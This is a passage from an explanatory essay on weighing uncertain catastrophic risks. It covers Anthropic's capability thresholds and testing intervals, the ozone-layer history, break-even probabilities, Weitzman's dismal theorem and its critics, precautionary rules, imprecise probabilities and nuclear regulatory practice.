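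Anthropic's argument about competitors has some merit. If one company pauses and the others don't, the danger may barely decrease, and the companies with the weakest protections set the pace. London doesn't have this problem because no rival city gains when it builds a flood wall. But the main benefit of fixing a trigger in advance is that nobody can reopen the argument when acting becomes expensive. A company that may pause but hasn't promised to will face that argument at the worst time, when it has a valuable model ready to sell.

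The thresholds did have an effect, however. Anthropic introduced the May 2025 protections as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that its model had passed the threshold. This is a sensible way to use an unclear measurement when the safeguard is not too burdensome.

### Between one test and the next

A common objection to capability thresholds is that a model could pass one between tests. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests from three months to six, to avoid rushed work. A quantity that doubles every 3.6 months grows 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. In the worst case, the level passes the trigger just after a test, so the safety margin has to cover the full interval plus the response time. If the response takes 15 months, the trigger would need to be 1/32 of the danger level with tests every three months, and 1/57 with tests every six.

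Anthropic's first safety policy called for a sixfold buffer, measured in the computing power used for training, so that tests would give a warning while a model was still well short of the dangerous level. In 2024 the company admitted that its methods couldn't predict such a margin with confidence, and that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Tests that leave out these techniques can miss a threshold that the model has already passed.

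The objection is weaker if companies test each new model rather than testing at fixed intervals, since they know when they are training one. But they don't know how large the next jump in capability will be. A new model may do well on a task that its predecessor always failed, whereas the average sea level can't rise by a metre from one year to the next.

One way of passing the fourth threshold, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, is even harder to catch in time. Anthropic would compare the current pace with the fastest it had seen over at least three generations of models. The policy allows the company to act when it expects a doubling. If it waited to observe one, AI would already be speeding up its own development when the safeguards were due to start.

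### The ozone layer

Waiting until a danger is measured sounds like a cautious rule, and the history of the ozone layer is a good test of it. Ozone in the stratosphere absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy some of it. CFCs hardly react with anything near the ground, so they last long enough to drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine:

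Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is free again at the end of the reaction cycle, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland estimated that CFCs would stay in the atmosphere for 40 to 150 years.

Some of the case against CFCs rested on measurement. James Lovelock had found a CFC in the air from Britain to the Antarctic, and chemists could study the reactions in a laboratory. But nobody had observed any ozone loss caused by CFCs. Governments acted anyway, on a small scale. Oregon passed a ban on CFC spray cans in 1975, and the United States banned most of them nationally in 1978. Sweden announced a ban the same year, and Canada and Norway also restricted them. World CFC production fell for some years, then rose again as other uses grew.

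Meanwhile, the estimated danger kept changing. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual global loss of ozone at about 7% in 1976 and 16% in 1979, then lowered it to 5–9% in 1982 and 2–4% in 1984. A government that followed these estimates closely would have become less concerned just before scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985.

In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that October ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. A NASA satellite had also recorded the low values, but software had flagged them as probable errors, and researchers were still checking them.

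For two years scientists disagreed about the cause. Some blamed chlorine, which might destroy ozone much faster on the surfaces of icy clouds. Others suggested a change in the winds, or nitrogen compounds produced by a peak in the Sun's activity. On 16 September 1987, before this was settled, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. Research flights from Chile that August and September found high levels of chlorine monoxide where ozone was low, and the team announced its first results two weeks after the signing. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that man-made chlorine was mainly responsible for the Antarctic loss, and that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere.

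Governments that waited for measured damage to the ozone layer before acting on CFCs would have done nothing until 1985, or until late 1987 or 1988 if they also wanted the cause settled. The delay would have mattered because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for so long. Even with the action governments took, scientists expect Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level only around 2066.

This case supports acting on theory alone less than people sometimes suggest. Before 1985, governments had restricted few uses of CFCs other than spray cans. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the Montreal talks relied on the global models and never discussed Antarctica, but the news from Halley Bay very probably had some influence on the governments involved. Stronger measures followed as the evidence grew stronger. The treaty required its members to review the science at least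 every four years, and in 1990 they agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000. Two years later they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996.

Governments learned the correct cause early from theory, but the theory was badly wrong about where the damage would appear and how fast. Measurements revealed the error, and the treaty was flexible enough for governments to respond.

Acting early was also cheap. Manufacturers of spray cans could switch to propane and butane, which cost less than CFCs, or sell pumps and roll-on sticks. Substitutes for refrigerators took longer, but a few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs and could expect to sell the replacements. Fossil fuels still supply most of the world's energy, so replacing them is a much larger job. An AI company that holds back its most capable model has no cheap substitute to offer its customers. The ozone case therefore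 strongly supports taking inexpensive precautions before the harm appears, but gives less support for expensive ones.

### When it is reasonable to wait

Waiting for a measurement makes most sense when the danger changes slowly. At the Thames walls, for example, the sea rises by only a few millimetres a year, so a check every five years will catch any change of pace while it is still small. That schedule would be far too slow for a danger that doubles every few months.

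People also need to be able to undo any harm that happens while they wait. A wall that is slightly too low for a few years adds some risk of flooding, but only until it is raised. But CFCs and carbon dioxide stay in the air long after emissions stop. Waiting can also be a bad choice for an ice sheet that changes slowly, because by the time satellites confirmed that rapid retreat had begun, it might be impossible to stop.

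Finally, the response has to be finished before the trend reaches the danger level. Whether it is depends partly on earlier preparation. The Environment Agency can't slow sea-level rise, but it can secure land and finish designs before it needs a new barrier. An AI company can likewise develop and test safeguards before any model requires them. If such preparation cut a 15-month response to 3.6 months, the response could start when the measured quantity was at half the danger level, rather than at an eighteenth of it.

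## Acting on an uncertain probability of catastrophe

A city can measure sea level, so it can decide in advance how high the sea must rise before it raises its flood walls. Nobody can measure the approach of most unprecedented catastrophes this way, so anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing one has to work with an uncertain probability.

The usual method is to calculate an *expected value* by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A 1% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $10, so someone who cares only about the average result would pay up to $10 to remove it.

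### The break-even probability

This seems to require an exact probability, but often it is enough to know whether the probability is above a certain level. Suppose a measure costs C and removes a share r of the risk of losing L. If the probability of the loss is p, the measure saves p × r × L on average. It is worth buying if that is more than C, so the *break-even probability* is

p = C ÷ (r × L)

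For example, suppose a measure costs $10 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion loss, roughly a year's output of the world economy. Its expected benefit exceeds its cost if the risk is above 1 in 1,000.

People who disagree about the probability can therefore agree about the measure. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction from AI was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Both are above the 0.1% threshold, so on these figures both groups should want the measure. The sceptics in the later project, at 0.1%, would have no reason to prefer either choice.

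People who apply the test can still disagree about how well the measure works and how to value the loss. If the measure removes a thousandth of the risk instead of a tenth, the break-even probability rises to 10%, and if it increases the risk, no probability is high enough to justify it. Counting $1 million for each of 8 billion lives would make extinction a loss of $8,000 trillion and lower the break-even probability to 1 in 80,000. If the $100 trillion loss is 50 years away and a government discounts the future at 3% a year, the break-even probability rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 230.

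Money spent on preventing one catastrophe is not available for preventing others. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2010), the economist Robert Pindyck imagines 12 possible catastrophes, each of which would justify spending 10% of national income if it were the only one. Paying for all 12 would take 120% of national income. A government that evaluates the spending on each catastrophe separately can therefore approve far more than it can afford.

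### Giving weak estimates less weight

The break-even test gives the same result whether the 1% is a guess or a well-tested estimate. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, objects to this kind of reasoning in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011).

One of Karnofsky's examples is a website that ranks beers. It adds ten imaginary reviews, each at the site's average score of 3.66, to every beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores only 3.97, while a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70. The three perfect reviews count for less because they could easily be luck.

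Karnofsky proposes doing the same with estimates of how much good an action would do. Start with a prior that has mean m and spread s, where the spread is the standard deviation, the typical distance from the mean. If the new estimate is x and its typical error is e, and both follow bell curves, Bayes's rule gives

adjusted estimate = (m ÷ s² + x ÷ e²) ÷ (1 ÷ s² + 1 ÷ e²)

With a prior of mean 0 and spread 1, an estimate of 10 becomes:

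| Typical error of the estimate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 |
| 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

Anyone choosing among many options has another reason to make this adjustment. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains that the option with the highest estimate usually turns out worse than expected, even if the estimates are unbiased. If ten projects are all worthless and each estimate has a typical error of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average. Similarly, a government that ranks dangers by estimated size will tend to put overestimated ones at the top.

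The main objection is that the adjusted estimate depends mostly on the prior. In the example above, an estimate of 10 with an error of 3 shrinks to 1. If the prior had a spread of 3 instead of 1, the same estimate would shrink only to 5. David Barry, who commented on the post, showed how much the choice of prior could matter for a charity treating a parasitic disease. He started from an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that it described one of the best 5% of such charities. The prior estimate for a typical charity is then about $4,500 per life if the cost-effectiveness of nearly all these charities lies within a 10,000-fold range, but about $260 if the range is only tenfold.

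Karnofsky admits that priors are hard to justify formally, but argues that ignoring them is worse, because people know something about how much their actions usually achieve. That is a good answer for charities, many of which have been running for years, but it is less helpful for measures against extinction, because nobody has a record of how well those usually work.

Giving a weak estimate less weight can also raise the estimated risk, so it isn't the same as assuming that the danger is small. The accident rate Raju counted for existing reactors is more than 700 times the rate the EPR's maker calculated. Someone who used that record as a prior, and weighted it equally with the maker's figure on a logarithmic scale, would arrive at about 27 times the maker's figure.

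### Weitzman's dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman thought that ignorance about extreme outcomes was a reason to take them more seriously. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he proved what he called the *dismal theorem*, which has two steps.

The first concerns the tail of the distribution. Suppose the possible outcomes follow a bell curve. If we know its spread, we can calculate that very bad outcomes are extremely unlikely. But if we have to estimate the spread from past observations, the true spread may be larger than our estimate, and we have to average over all its possible values. The table compares a known spread with one estimated from ten observations, using a prior that treats each tenfold step in the spread as equally likely.

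| How much worse than average | Chance if the spread is known | Chance if the spread is estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times the spread | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 3,700 |
| 10 times the spread | 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 1.3 million |

The estimated distribution has a *fat tail*, meaning that probability falls only as a power of the distance from the average. More observations make the tail thinner, but it remains fat with any finite number of them.

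The second step concerns how much losses matter. An extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. In a formula that economists often use, if people's consumption falls to a fraction c of today's level, an extra dollar is worth

1 ÷ c^η

times as much as it is today. The number η describes how strongly people dislike risk, and Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible value. An extra dollar is then worth four times as much if consumption halves and 10,000 times as much if it falls to 1%.

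Weitzman applies the bell curve to the logarithm of consumption, so each further step into the tail divides consumption by the same factor. At a distance x into the tail, the probability falls roughly as 1 ÷ x^m, while the value of an extra dollar grows as exp(ηx), where m and η are positive constants. Their product may shrink at first, but it eventually grows without limit because an exponential always overtakes a power. More data increases m, which only delays this growth. The average value of a guaranteed extra dollar in the future is therefore infinite. Taken literally, this means society should give up nearly all its income to reduce the danger even slightly.

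Weitzman instead made the result finite by setting a floor on consumption, below which civilization would not survive. The answer then depends on the floor. If it is 1% of today's consumption, an extra dollar can be worth at most 10,000 times what it is worth today, and if it is 0.1%, the limit is a million times. Weitzman concluded that economists who left out the far tail couldn't trust their advice on climate policy.

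Weitzman's figures for the climate now look too high, though his theorem doesn't depend on them. He guessed, from 22 studies available in 2007 and an allowance for carbon released by thawing soils, that doubling greenhouse gases had a 5% chance of eventually causing more than 10°C of warming. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gives only about a 5% chance that climate sensitivity is above 5°C, although that measure excludes carbon from thawing soils.

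### Replies to Weitzman

In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), the economist William Nordhaus points out that a fat tail produces an infinite expected loss only if it is fat enough and people dislike extreme losses strongly enough. In his simpler model, the probability of consumption near c is proportional to c^k when c is small, and η measures the strength of this dislike. The expected loss is finite if η is less than k + 2, as when k = 1.5 and η = 2.5. It is infinite when k = 1 and η = 3.5.

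Nordhaus also thinks the formula for the value of a dollar is unrealistic when consumption is near zero. Suppose deflecting an asteroid that might wipe out everyone's consumption would cost $10 trillion. According to the formula, society should pay even if the chance of an impact were 10⁻²⁰ or far smaller, which no real society would do.

A third objection is that the theorem doesn't include policies, whose value depends on how much of the danger they can remove. If nothing could stop the very largest asteroids, their probability wouldn't affect what anyone should do, however much they added to the expected loss.

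Nordhaus suggests a way to check whether the tail matters for a particular decision. Suppose a building code plans for the worst earthquake in 100 years and keeps houses 100 metres from a fault. Officials can repeat the analysis for the worst earthquake in 1,000 years, then 10,000 years. If the best distance soon stops changing, they can ignore anything rarer. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, the decision depends on the tail and there may be no best distance. Nordhaus examined ancient climates and past collapses in consumption and found no evidence that climate change is a case of this second kind. But past economic collapses are weak evidence about one caused by a much hotter climate.

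Pindyck focuses on the value of an extra dollar, which should become very large as people approach starvation, but not infinite. To show what difference a limit makes, he compares two distributions for warming by the end of the century. Both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. The thin-tailed one gives a 0.7% chance of more than 10°C, and the fat-tailed one 4.1%. In this deliberately simple model, 10°C of warming destroys 91% of consumption. The table shows the average value of an extra dollar, relative to a world without warming, if that value stops rising at a given temperature:

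| Warming at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| Never | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a limit at 6°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives a stronger case for cutting emissions because it has more probability at moderately high temperatures, such as 3 or 4°C, even though it has less in the far tail.

The table also supports part of Weitzman's argument. Moving the limit from 6°C to 20°C hardly changes the thin-tailed result but more than doubles the fat-tailed one, and nobody knows where the limit should be. Weitzman had made the same point about his floor, which removes the infinity but leaves a number that depends on an arbitrary choice. Weitzman (2011) later stressed that the basic ideas mattered more to him than the technicalities. Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that fat tails don't justify unlimited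 spending, but they and Weitzman agree that a study of climate policy should include extreme outcomes.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

Nordhaus's asteroid is an example of a wider problem with expected value. In a thought experiment known as *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger demands $10 and threatens to use magic powers to harm 1,000 trillion people if you refuse. If you think there is a one in a trillion chance that the threat is real, the expected number of people harmed is 1,000, so you should apparently pay. If you become more sceptical, the stranger can name a larger number.

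Karnofsky's answer is that the adjustment for weak estimates removes the problem. If a claim of size X has a typical error that is also X, and the prior has mean 0 and spread 1, the adjusted value is

X ÷ (X² + 1)

Larger claimed threats then count for less. A claim of 10 counts as about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 as about 0.001.

In a comment on the post, Toby Ord agreed that people should adjust weak estimates but objected that a bell-shaped prior is wrong for cases like this. Such a prior makes extreme outcomes almost impossible before anyone looks at the evidence. Some wars and pandemics have killed millions of times as many people as an ordinary accident, so a prior for harm should have a fatter tail. But the problem returns if the tail is fat enough that large claims no longer shrink towards zero.

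Another solution is to limit how much any loss can count, as Pindyck does. A small enough probability then stops mattering, but a catastrophe at the limit counts the same as one ten times worse. People could also ignore probabilities below some cut-off. But a danger of 1 in 1,000 a year is about 1 in 365,000 a day, so whether it falls below the cut-off depends on the period over which they measure it.

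None of these solutions is fully satisfactory, but most of the disputed estimates are much higher than the stranger's one in a trillion. A 3% danger is not a Pascal's mugging, even if the estimate is poor. Homeowners reasonably insure against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in a given year.

The chance that one person's action makes a difference can be tiny even when a catastrophe is quite likely. Karnofsky describes meeting people who think that charities working to prevent extinction must be the best ones to support at "any imaginable probability of success". A donor's effect on the risk of extinction could be as speculative as the stranger's magic.

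### Choosing the least bad worst case

Some people would rather not use probabilities that are this uncertain. One alternative is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Decision theorists call this rule *maximin*, and it is one way to make the *precautionary principle* precise. In its strong form, the principle requires regulating an activity even when nobody can show that significant harm is likely.

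Used everywhere, maximin would be absurd. Nobody would cross a road to collect a prize, because the worst outcome of crossing is death. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to cases that meet four conditions, three of them adapted from John Rawls:

- Decision-makers have little reliable information about the probabilities.
- They care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
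- The other options could lead to unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats they consider are realistic.

The ban on CFC spray cans in the 1970s fits these conditions fairly well. Estimates of the damage to the ozone layer were unreliable, consumers lost little by switching to other sprays, severe damage would have been unacceptable, and laboratory chemistry showed that the threat was realistic. Advanced AI fits less well, because many people care a great deal about its possible benefits, such as new medicines.

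The philosopher Jeroen Hopster says that scholars of the precautionary principle agree on little except that the threat must be realistic. But it is hard to define "realistic" without bringing back a judgment of probability. Most people would exclude the stranger with magic powers and include the collapse of an ice sheet. Black holes from a particle collider are harder to classify, because physicists have described how they might form but have good reasons to think they would be harmless.

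The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to precaution in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He argues that the strong version of the principle "leads in no direction at all", because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk. A regulator who must avoid all possible harms can neither allow an activity nor ban it.

After the Fukushima accident, Germany shut down roughly half of its nuclear capacity, a precaution that carried risks of its own. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (2022), Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. They estimated that the phase-out cost 3 to 8 billion euros a year, mostly because of deaths from air pollution.

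Defenders of precaution can reply that maximin compares the worst cases on both sides, so it gives an answer when one is clearly worse. This rebuts the charge of paralysis, but not the German example. A reactor accident might well be worse than a year of coal smoke, but the smoke is nearly certain to kill people and the accident is very unlikely, a difference that maximin leaves out.

Sunstein accepts some precaution. Spending money to prevent a small chance of complete disaster can be sensible, just as buying insurance can. In the later article *Maximin*, Sunstein calls the maximin rule generally a bad idea for regulation but attractive in some circumstances, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. Even then, an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits may lead to the same decision.

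Other critics doubt that one principle can cover every case. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues that a few precautionary practices from navigation match people's intuitions better than Gardiner's rule does.

### Deciding with a range of probabilities

Using a range of probabilities is a middle option between using one and using none. An *imprecise probability* is a set of probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. Lohn's Belief and Plausibility are one way to describe such a range.

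*Climate Change Assessments* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2017) reviews rules for making decisions with these sets of probabilities. The best known rule is to calculate each option's expected value under every probability in the set, then choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. This is less extreme than maximin, because it uses the worst believable probability instead of the worst possible outcome. A milder version ranks options by a weighted average of their lowest and highest expected values.

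To see how the rules differ, suppose that a technology might cause a $100 trillion catastrophe. The best estimate of the probability is 0.5%, but the evidence is consistent with anything from 0.01% to 5%. A government has four options, including the $10 billion measure from earlier. All the figures are invented, and amounts are in trillions of dollars:

| Option | Cost | Share of risk removed | Expected loss at 0.01% | Expected loss at 0.5% | Expected loss at 5% | Worst outcome |
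|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | None | 0.01 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 100 |
| Modest measure | 0.01 | 10% | 0.02 | 0.46 | 4.51 | 100.01 |
| Strict measure | 1 | 90% | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.50 | 101 |
| Give up the technology | 20 | 100% | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

A government that uses expected value and its best estimate of 0.5% will choose the modest measure, which has the lowest expected loss at that probability. If it uses maximin, it will give up the technology, because every other option could still end in catastrophe. If it minimizes expected loss at the highest probability in the range, it will choose the strict measure.

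The maximin choice is hard to defend here. Even if the catastrophe were otherwise certain, the strict measure would have an expected loss of $11 trillion, which is less than the $20 trillion cost of giving up. Giving up would be better only if the government strongly disliked large losses, as people do in Weitzman's model. If giving up were impossible, the maximin choice would be to do nothing, because the catastrophe could happen under every option and doing nothing would make the worst outcome slightly cheaper.

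The range-based rule also has a weakness, because its answer depends on the top of the range. The strict measure has a lower expected loss than the modest one only if the probability is above about 1.2%, so if the government cut off its range at 1%, it would choose the modest measure instead. It would also choose the modest measure if it kept the original range but used the weighted version of the rule and gave the worst case less than about a quarter of the weight.

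*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) lists *minimax regret* among cautious rules. This rule compares each option with the one that would have been best. The strict measure also does well by this standard. At worst, its expected loss exceeds the best option's by about $1 trillion, compared with $3 trillion for the modest measure and $3.5 trillion for doing nothing.

Brian Hill, who co-wrote *Climate Change Assessments*, proposes that the width of the probability range should depend on what is at stake. For example, an accident at a nuclear plant near a town and being caught on a bus without a ticket might have the same small chance, which people can't estimate precisely. If the losses and gains from the plant are exactly 100,000 times those from the bus ride, expected value and the usual range-based rules treat the two decisions alike. Hill thinks it reasonable to be more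 cautious about the plant.

Under Hill's approach, a decision-maker forms several ranges, one inside another. The narrowest contains the best-supported probabilities, and the wider a range is, the more confident the decision-maker is that it contains the true probability. The decision-maker uses the narrow range when little is at stake and a wider one when a great deal is. In the example above, suppose the government has medium confidence that the probability lies between 0.2% and 1%, and high confidence that it lies between 0.01% and 5%. For a $100 trillion catastrophe, it would use the wider range and choose the strict measure. If every amount were a million times smaller, it could use the narrower range and choose the modest measure.

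Bradley and colleagues like this approach partly because it suits the way the IPCC reports its findings. In 2013, for example, the IPCC had high confidence that climate sensitivity was likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C, but only medium confidence that it was very unlikely to be above 6°C. Someone making a low-stakes decision could rely on both statements, but for a high-stakes decision it would be safer to rely only on the first and allow for a more than 10% chance that sensitivity is above 6°C. Hill's approach needs only a ranking of confidence from low to high, whereas several competing rules need a numerical measure of confidence, which the IPCC doesn't provide.

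But someone still has to decide what counts as high stakes and how much confidence high stakes require, and those choices can determine the result. Scientists also might not be able to supply the ranges. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC couldn't apply a related proposal coherently and that trying might mislead readers. *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (2025), by the people who made the proposal, defends it against a critic.

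The philosopher John Broome, whom Bradley and colleagues quote, advises people to keep to expected value and do their best with the probabilities rather than use ranges. This approach is consistent, and it works well when a reasonable change in the probability wouldn't change the decision. When it would, as in the example above, a single number doesn't show that the decision depends on which probability is chosen.

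### Comparing the options instead

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission regularly has to make decisions of this kind. Siu and colleagues explain that it treats the results of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as one input among several. The agency was already considering risk arguments in the early 1980s, when plant owners asked to keep safety equipment out of service for longer, and it formally adopted a policy of using PRA more widely in 1995.

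For many such requests, the agency looks mainly at how much the change would raise the core damage frequency. Under its Regulatory Guide 1.174, it will normally consider an increase below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. It will consider an increase between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ only if the plant's total core damage frequency is below about 10⁻⁴, and it normally won't consider an increase above 10⁻⁵. The plant must also keep adequate safety margins and several layers of protection, and its owner must monitor the effects of the change.

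Suppose the owner of the plant with two emergency generators wants to take one out of service for three more days a year. The plant loses its grid connection 0.05 times a year. During those three days, it would depend on the other generator, which fails one time in 100. Core damage from this cause would then occur at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year, instead of the usual 5 × 10⁻⁶. Over three days, that adds about 4 × 10⁻⁶ to the yearly frequency, so the agency would consider the request if the plant's total core damage frequency were low enough.

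This comparison is more reliable than the total because some errors cancel. If the analysts forgot about earthquakes that burst pipes, and such earthquakes add 10⁻⁴ a year whether or not the generator is available, the total is far too low but the difference is still right. Other errors don't cancel. If the plant loses its grid connection ten times as often as the analysts think, their estimate of the increase is ten times too low. And if they left out floods, they would see no benefit from moving the generators to higher ground, which might be the most valuable change. The agency still needs a rough estimate of the total for its middle category.

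Comparing options this way is harder when no detailed model of the catastrophe exists. For example, nobody can calculate how much a particular safety test reduces the risk from AI, so the reduction may be as uncertain as the risk itself.

Sometimes a measure is worthwhile at every probability in the range. After Fukushima, American nuclear plants bought portable pumps and generators that can help after a blackout whatever caused it, so their value doesn't depend on predicting the right disaster. Some measures also pay for themselves in other ways. If the modest measure in the example saved $10 billion by preventing ordinary accidents, it would be better than doing nothing however small the risk of catastrophe. But the strict measure would need nearly $1 trillion of such savings to be the best choice at the bottom of the range, so a government considering it would still have to argue about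 the probability.
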